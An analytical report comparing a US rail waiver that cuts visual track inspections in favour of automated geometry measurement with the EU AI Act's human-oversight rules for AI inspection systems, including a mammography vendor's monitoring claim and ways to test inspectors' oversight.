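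Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for severe defects in the first month, according to the rail union BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026). Under the waiver, those routes should have gone back to two visual inspections a week. BNSF reported over 1,000 miles that its machines had not tested. The union also counts three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver routes in just over a month, but doesn't give their causes or say how many derailments those routes usually have.

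### The derailments near Altoona

Four trains derailed in 2026 on Norfolk Southern's line just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania. Two derailed after the waiver began to cover the line, on 11 August and 23 October. But the company says it has not reduced visual inspections in the region and uses automated measurement there only as a supplement, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026).

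If that is correct, the derailments happened with at least as much inspection as before, so they aren't evidence against the waiver. They may also have had nothing to do with the track. The Altoona Mirror's *Off the rails* (2026) reported after the August derailment that the investigation was still under way. The company has to list each visual inspection in its monthly reports, so the regulator can check the company's statement.

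### Which faults each method can find

The table combines information from the regulator, the railroads and track inspectors.

| Fault | Geometry measurement | Other technology | Visual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rails too far apart, uneven or out of line | Yes, precisely | Not needed | Larger errors |
| Worn ties | Only if the rails move | Cameras, on some lines | Yes |
| Loose or missing fastenings | Only if the rails move | Unproven | Missing ones, but not always weak ones |
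| Broken rails and joint bars | No | Cameras or electrical circuits, on some lines | If visible |
| Cracks inside a rail | No | Internal rail tests, required separately | No |
| Faults in switches and frogs | Partly, with false readings | Unproven | Yes |
| Vegetation, blocked drains and washouts | Only a resulting dip | Radar, for the ground under the track | Yes |

The railroads are right about the first row of the table, and the unions are right about most of the others. The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The Association of American Railroads (2025) accepts that people are best at judging vegetation, frogs and turnouts, and the unions support geometry measurement to supplement visual inspection.

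The third row shows why the division isn't clean. On 2 February 2026, a commuter train derailed outside Toronto's Union Station after screws had loosened, deteriorated or gone missing along nine consecutive ties. The rail had shifted by about 3.5 centimetres. According to CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026), the operator's investigation found that inspectors can't reliably judge by eye how firmly a screw holds. Machines measured the track geometry there only once a year. Monthly measurements might have caught the shifting rail, although the original fault was in the fastenings.

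### Counting the defects

BMWED claims that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects. The Transportation Trades Department more carefully says 26% of the types of defects that an inspector can find. That percentage depends on how finely defects are divided into types. In their letter to the transport secretary, Larsen and Titus (2025), two members of Congress, count all geometry faults as one type, which would make the percentage much smaller. The percentage also doesn't show how common or dangerous each type is.

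AAR prefers to cite BNSF's pilot, in which automated inspection found 200 defects for every one found by eye. BMWED answers that in the first month of the waiver, people found about 3,573 defects and machines about 454, a ratio of almost eight to one in favour of people. The railroad figures on BMWED's website add up to only 3,170 and 247, but people still found far more. Such ratios mean little unless they separate the types of fault. The records that railroads submitted before starting, as summarised by the union, allow that separation.

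| | Geometry defects found by people | Other defects found by people | Defects found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 156 | 6,986 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 16 | 629 | 35 |
| CSX | 0 | 252 | 60 |

Automated systems found more than twice as many track geometry defects as human inspectors did at Union Pacific, and more than four times as many at BNSF. CSX's inspectors found no geometry defects. Human inspectors found thousands of other defects that geometry systems aren't designed to detect.

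Some of the machines' findings may be false alarms. At CSX, inspectors couldn't find a third of the defects they went to verify. But the machines measure the track under the weight of a train, so some of these defects may be real and disappear once the train has passed.

Although the machines are best at detecting geometry defects, BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 severe ones and its machines found only 10. The inspectors may have reached these defects first, or found them on track that the machines didn't cover. Either way, fewer visual inspections could let some serious geometry defects go unnoticed for longer.

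### Why one kind of inspection may not replace another

Suppose inspections take place every T days, and each has a chance s of finding a particular fault. A new fault waits an average of T/2 days for the first inspection, plus another T days for each inspection that misses it. The average number of misses is (1 − s)/s, so

average wait = T/2 + T × (1 − s)/s = T × (1/s − 1/2)

Halving the number of visual inspections doubles the interval between them, T, and so doubles the wait to detect any fault that only people can find. The detection rates and the 90-day starting point in this table are invented.

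| Fault | Inspection | Average wait before | Average wait after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven rails | A machine that finds 95%, every 90 days before and every 30 after | 50 days | 17 days |
| Failing fastening | A person who finds 50%, twice a week before and once after | 5 days | 10.5 days |

The railroad now finds each uneven rail about 33 days sooner and each failing fastening about 5 days later. If fastenings fail more than about six times as often as rails become uneven, the total time that trains run over undetected faults goes up. Even if the total falls, the track could become more dangerous, because some faults can derail the next train while others can safely go undetected for a month. A railroad that already measured its track every week would find uneven rails no sooner but would still find failing fastenings later.

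Gordon answers that the faults machines can't detect grow slowly, so people can look for them less often. That may be true of worn ties. But cracks in joints and switches can appear rapidly, according to a CSX inspector quoted in World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026), a partisan article against the waiver. Jefferies himself praises a detector that checks for broken rails every ten minutes, so the railroad doesn't have to wait for the next visual inspection. Such frequent checks would be hard to justify if broken rails developed slowly.

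A better argument for the waiver is that inspectors with fewer miles to cover could look more carefully. In the example, an inspector who visits once a week instead of twice would have to find 80% of failing fastenings on each visit, up from 50%, to keep the average time before one is found at about 5 days.

The 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train near Joplin, Montana, which killed three people, shows that track inspection could be improved. According to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*, a BNSF inspector had driven over the track twice that week without getting out to walk it. On one of those days, he worked 16 hours and covered 127 miles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said a walking inspection would probably have found the defects.

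The NTSB wrote that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track" (quoted in Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2025). The waiver doesn't require railroads to spend the time they save on more careful inspections. A BNSF inspector told the Independent that automation had meant fewer inspectors and more work for each, with two people now covering over 90 miles where three used to cover about 70.

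Track measurement could also have increased without any cut in visual inspections. In October 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) proposed a rule that would have required regular geometry measurement on most busy lines. A bill now in Congress, the Secure Tracks Act, would legally require two visual inspections a week.

### What data would settle the question

The waiver's automatic safeguard responds only to geometry defects. If failing fastenings or cracked joints became more common, a railroad could keep its reduced inspections as long as its rails stayed in the right position. The regulator would have to notice the problem in the monthly reports or its own inspections and then pause the waiver.

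If people inspect the track half as often and report fewer defects, the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the track is better or they have missed more. Inspectors from outside the railroad could resolve this by walking a random sample of the track, recording every fault and estimating how long it had been there. The regulator already has its own measuring cars, which found about 4.5 geometry defects per 100 miles in the first 11 months of 2024 (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024), but it would need people to find the other faults.

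The outside inspectors would also need similar track for comparison. Each railroad now chooses which lines to include and compares their condition before and after the waiver, so a mild winter or a large repair budget could look like a benefit of automation. A fairer test would pair lines with similar traffic, speed and weather, and randomly choose which line in each pair gets one visual inspection a week. Both lines would get the same geometry measurement, so any difference in the other faults would come from the missing inspection.

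Derailments are the most important outcome, but they are too rare to show quickly whether the waiver affects safety. The Independent cites nearly 15,000 main-line accidents blamed on track defects in 45 years, or about 330 a year. BMWED estimates that nearly a third of the large railroads' track would be under the waiver from July. At the historical rate, that track would have about 110 accidents a year. By a standard calculation, it would take about seven years to reliably detect a 10% increase, but the waiver expires after five.

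## What the rules require of human oversight

The American track waiver fixes how often a person must look at a railway line. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets no such frequency, but its Article 14 lists what people must be able to do while a high-risk AI system is in use, such as overruling its output or stopping it. These duties won't apply to most of the inspection systems they cover until August 2028, and may never apply to many factory systems.

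### Which inspection systems count as high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, AI in regulated products is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. That product must also need a conformity assessment (a check against the legal requirements) by an outside body. AI for listed uses such as hiring and policing can count as high-risk under a separate rule that rarely applies to inspection.

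Software that reads medical scans is itself a medical device. Vara's mammography system is in Class IIb, which requires an outside assessment, so the system meets both conditions.

Factory cameras are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat AI as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. This includes AI that detects worn safety-related parts, but not AI that checks the quality of features unrelated to safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, similarly excludes quality control unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

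A camera that checks cups for blemishes is therefore not high-risk. A camera that checks brake discs is harder to classify. Someone may die if it passes a cracked disc, but a safety component has to be part of a regulated product, and the camera stays in the factory. It might count as part of the inspection machine, but under the amendment, Articles 13 and 14 no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. AI requirements for railway and aviation products also come through those products' own laws.

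| AI system | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Software that reads mammograms | High-risk, with Articles 13 and 14 applying directly |
| Camera that stops a robot when a person comes near | Similar duties through the machinery rules |
| Sensor on a train that detects worn brakes | Any duties would come through railway law |
| Camera that checks brake discs in a factory | Unclear |
| Camera that checks cups for blemishes | Not high-risk |

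### When the duties begin

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical scan readers. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisors were not in place on time.

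Many systems will stay exempt after that. A company that has sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, provided it makes no significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason not to update old software, although drift may be a good reason to update it. It is also unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change.

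The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the limits apply.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider (the company that sells the system) can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer (the hospital or factory that uses it) to implement. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

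The provider must enable these overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, including understanding what the system can and can't do and monitoring it for malfunctions and unexpected results. An inspector can do part of this monitoring from the screen, since a heatmap that lights up the edge of every photograph is obviously faulty. But missed defects leave no such sign, so monitoring for them takes follow-up data or second readings, which someone at a conveyor belt doesn't have.

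Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest clause, because awareness offers little protection. Videos about the pitfalls of AI hardly changed how much wrong suggestions influenced radiologists. A provider might try to satisfy the clause with a warning in the manual, but the article opens by requiring effective oversight, so a regulator could reasonably reject a warning that has no effect.

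The clause on correctly interpreting output mentions the available "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example, so it doesn't require a heatmap. This is sensible, because a heatmap that highlights the wrong area can do a lot of harm.

Overseers must be free, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is simple with decision support, but a line that rejects parts automatically needs a way to retrieve a part, and autonomous reporting needs a way to reopen a cleared scan. Working conditions can limit this freedom even when the software allows overrides, for example if inspectors have to justify every override in writing but never an agreement.

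Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state. A conveyor belt can stop with the parts still on it, but a screening programme has to continue because women are waiting for results. Its safe state is radiologists reading every image without the system. A hospital without enough radiologists for that can't stop the system safely, even with a stop button.

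### What Article 13 adds

Overseers depend on what the provider tells the deployer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover, among other things:

- the system's accuracy, the metrics used, and known circumstances that could change it
- foreseeable uses and misuses that could create risks
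- performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate
- information that helps to interpret the output and, where applicable, explain it
- the oversight measures under Article 14
- maintenance, software updates and, where relevant, how to use the logs

This list includes the accuracy of the AI system but does not expressly include the accuracy of a person using it. In the British mammography experiment, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it than when they worked alone. A hospital needs to know about such a drop to judge what its readers add. A provider would arguably have to disclose a known drop as a foreseeable risk, but it would have nothing to disclose if it had never measured the effect.

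### Every case or the whole system

Article 14 doesn't state whether a person has to see every case, but most of its wording fits supervision of the system as a whole. Oversight has to match the "level of autonomy", which would be an odd phrase if the law required a human decision each time. The clause on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that inform human decisions, which implies that the article also covers systems that don't.

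The fifth paragraph is the best evidence that the rules do not generally require a person to check each result. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and generally forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers evidently knew how to require a check of each result, and did so for one use. No earlier paragraph requires even one person to confirm each result, so the fifth does more than raise the number from one to two, although it describes the check as additional.

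The clause on overriding is the main argument for the stricter view. Someone must be able to reverse the output in any particular situation, and it's hard to see how anyone could reverse the result of a scan that nobody has looked at. But the law requires only that someone has this ability, and doesn't oblige them to use it each time. If a woman reports a lump after a clear result, a radiologist who can reopen her scan has the ability to reverse that result, even if the reversal comes late.

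Supervision of the whole system therefore probably satisfies Article 14, provided that people can reach individual cases and have some way to identify those that need attention. The amendment provides for European Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which should help. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already issued its own *Human oversight guideline*. Neither document can settle the question, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge.

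Permission under the AI Act doesn't override other rules either. A national screening guideline can still require a radiologist for every scan.

### Vara's claim about its monitoring

Vara claims that ATMON "provides the continuous human oversight the EU AI Act will require". ATMON returns a site to full human reading when its monitoring signals go outside set limits. The table compares the company's description with Article 14 of the Act.

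| What people must be able to do | What ATMON offers |
|---|---|
| Understand the system and spot malfunctions | Signals that something has changed, but not which cancers the AI missed |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing described, though staff could come to trust a quiet monitor too much |
| Interpret the output | Nothing described |
| Override or reverse a result | A return to full reading for the whole site, but no described way to reopen one scan |
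| Stop the system safely | A return to full reading, if the site has enough radiologists |

A more basic problem with the claim is that Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, and ATMON is software. Vara's press release doesn't identify anyone who watches the signals, describe their training, or specify whether they can stop the AI while every signal is still within its limits. An automatic switch back to human reading isn't human oversight, though it is a good safeguard and possibly a better one than a tired supervisor.

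ATMON could still be part of a lawful arrangement, because providers are supposed to build in tools that help people oversee the system. A hospital could give a named radiologist the authority to suspend autonomous reporting, along with access to every cleared scan and a regular sample to re-read. Vara's certificate doesn't show whether this would be enough, because it was issued under the medical-device rules, almost two years before Article 14 starts to apply.

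### Medical-device rules on the human-AI team

Medical-device regulators have gone further than Article 13 by considering how people perform with the AI. In October 2021, the American, Canadian and British regulators published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under one of them, developers of models with a human in the loop should focus on the performance of the human-AI team rather than that of the model alone. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate, published its own version of the principles in January 2025. Neither version is binding.

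In the United States, a 2020 FDA regulation on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images requires tests showing that the software improves image readers' performance. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also discusses evaluating the human-AI team, but FDA guidance is not legally binding.

A device can pass such a test while making its readers worse at catching its errors. Suppose 100 scans show cancer, and the AI marks 85 and misses 15. Without the AI, a reader finds 75 of the cancers, including 11 of those 15. With the AI, the reader finds 87, but only 6 of the 15. To know how much human oversight helps, regulators would need to see results for the AI's errors separately.

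### Grades of autonomy in aviation

The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) grades AI by how the work is divided between people and the system. The inspection examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | In aircraft inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Software sorts photographs by aircraft part |
| 1 | Assists a person | Software marks possible cracks for an inspector |
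| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Software passes clear images while an inspector supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Software passes parts with no inspector on duty |

Vara's autonomous triage would be at Level 3 for the scans it clears, unless someone were supervising closely enough to intervene in time.

The agency's concept papers discuss damage detection in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images, which resembles the factory and hospital tasks. The most useful rule for this work is that a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

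Applied strictly, this rule would cover many systems that seem only to assist the inspector. Suppose software marks three possible cracks on a turbine blade, and an inspector examines those three places carefully and the rest of the blade briefly. The inspector has verified the marks but relied on the software for the unmarked areas. Eye tracking in the chocolate-mould experiments showed people searching this way. To verify the output independently, the inspector would have to examine the whole blade before seeing any marks.

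EASA also holds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Article 14 would be stronger if it included this question.

None of this is binding yet. The latest proposal, Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper (EASA, 2026), covers operations in which the human is remote or absent. It was open for comments until 12 August 2026. A separate proposal from November 2025 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace reports that a follow-up proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the rules for each branch of aviation. Articles 13 and 14 don't apply to aircraft directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules on AI.

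### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

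All of these policies assume that people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes. Green reviews evidence that people often can't. The policies then make matters worse by letting an agency defend a flawed algorithm on the grounds that an official has the final say. If something goes wrong, that official gets the blame for failing at a task few people could do. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports a similar doubt about how well people evaluate AI decisions.

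The same thing could happen in a factory. Suppose an AI system misses 20 of every 100 defective parts, too many for the company to use it alone. The company assumes that inspectors will catch 80% of those misses, leaving 4, and approves the system. If automation bias leads the inspectors to catch only 40%, 12 defective parts get through, three times as many as the company assumed.

Green wrote about governments' use of algorithms in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. People disagree about what a good decision is in such cases, so it's difficult to measure whether an official has corrected a bad one. Inspection is easier to assess, because someone can cut the part open or wait for the biopsy. The evidence from inspection is also more mixed. For example, the Siemens workers with heatmaps corrected nearly all of their AI's few errors. Because oversight works in some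 settings and fails in others, a general rule that either trusts or dismisses it is unsafe.

Green largely accepts that organisations can test human oversight before they rely on it, but he objects to assuming, without evidence, that it works. He proposes that agencies should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then submit both claims to public review.

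### What a test of oversight would measure

Such a test would give inspectors a normal stream of cases containing AI errors that the organisers know about and the inspectors don't. It would measure at least the following:

| Measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Share of the AI's missed defects that inspectors catch | How much protection the human check provides |
| The same share when they work without the AI | Whether the AI makes them less careful |
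| Share of correct alarms that they dismiss | How much harm their overrides do |
| Results for each inspector | How weak the protection is on the worst shift |
| Time per case | Whether the check is possible at working speed |

Article 14 doesn't set a pass mark, so the organisation should set one in advance. It should also test inspectors on many different errors. An inspector who catches 9 of 10 errors could have a true detection rate from about 60% to 98%, while catching 90 of 100 narrows the range to about 83% to 94%. Showing the same 10 errors to 10 inspectors can't replace testing with more errors, because those 10 may happen to be easy.

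Testing inspectors with realistically rare errors takes a long time. If one part in every 1,000 has a planted error, an inspector has to check 100,000 parts to see 100 errors, which takes about three and a half working weeks at 5 seconds per part. A factory could avoid a special session by adding known defects to ordinary production, as airport security does by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A hospital could do the same with old scans, as long as the software identifies each one as a test immediately after the reader's verdict. Planted cases would also show whether vigilance declines over the months, which a single test before deployment can't.

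People who supervise a whole system need a different test. The organisers could replay recorded data with an added fault, such as images from a badly calibrated scanner, and measure how long the supervisors take to notice, how many cases the AI clears in the meantime, and whether anyone can find and re-read those cases. Some faults never show up in the monitoring signals, and only people who re-read cleared scans could find them.
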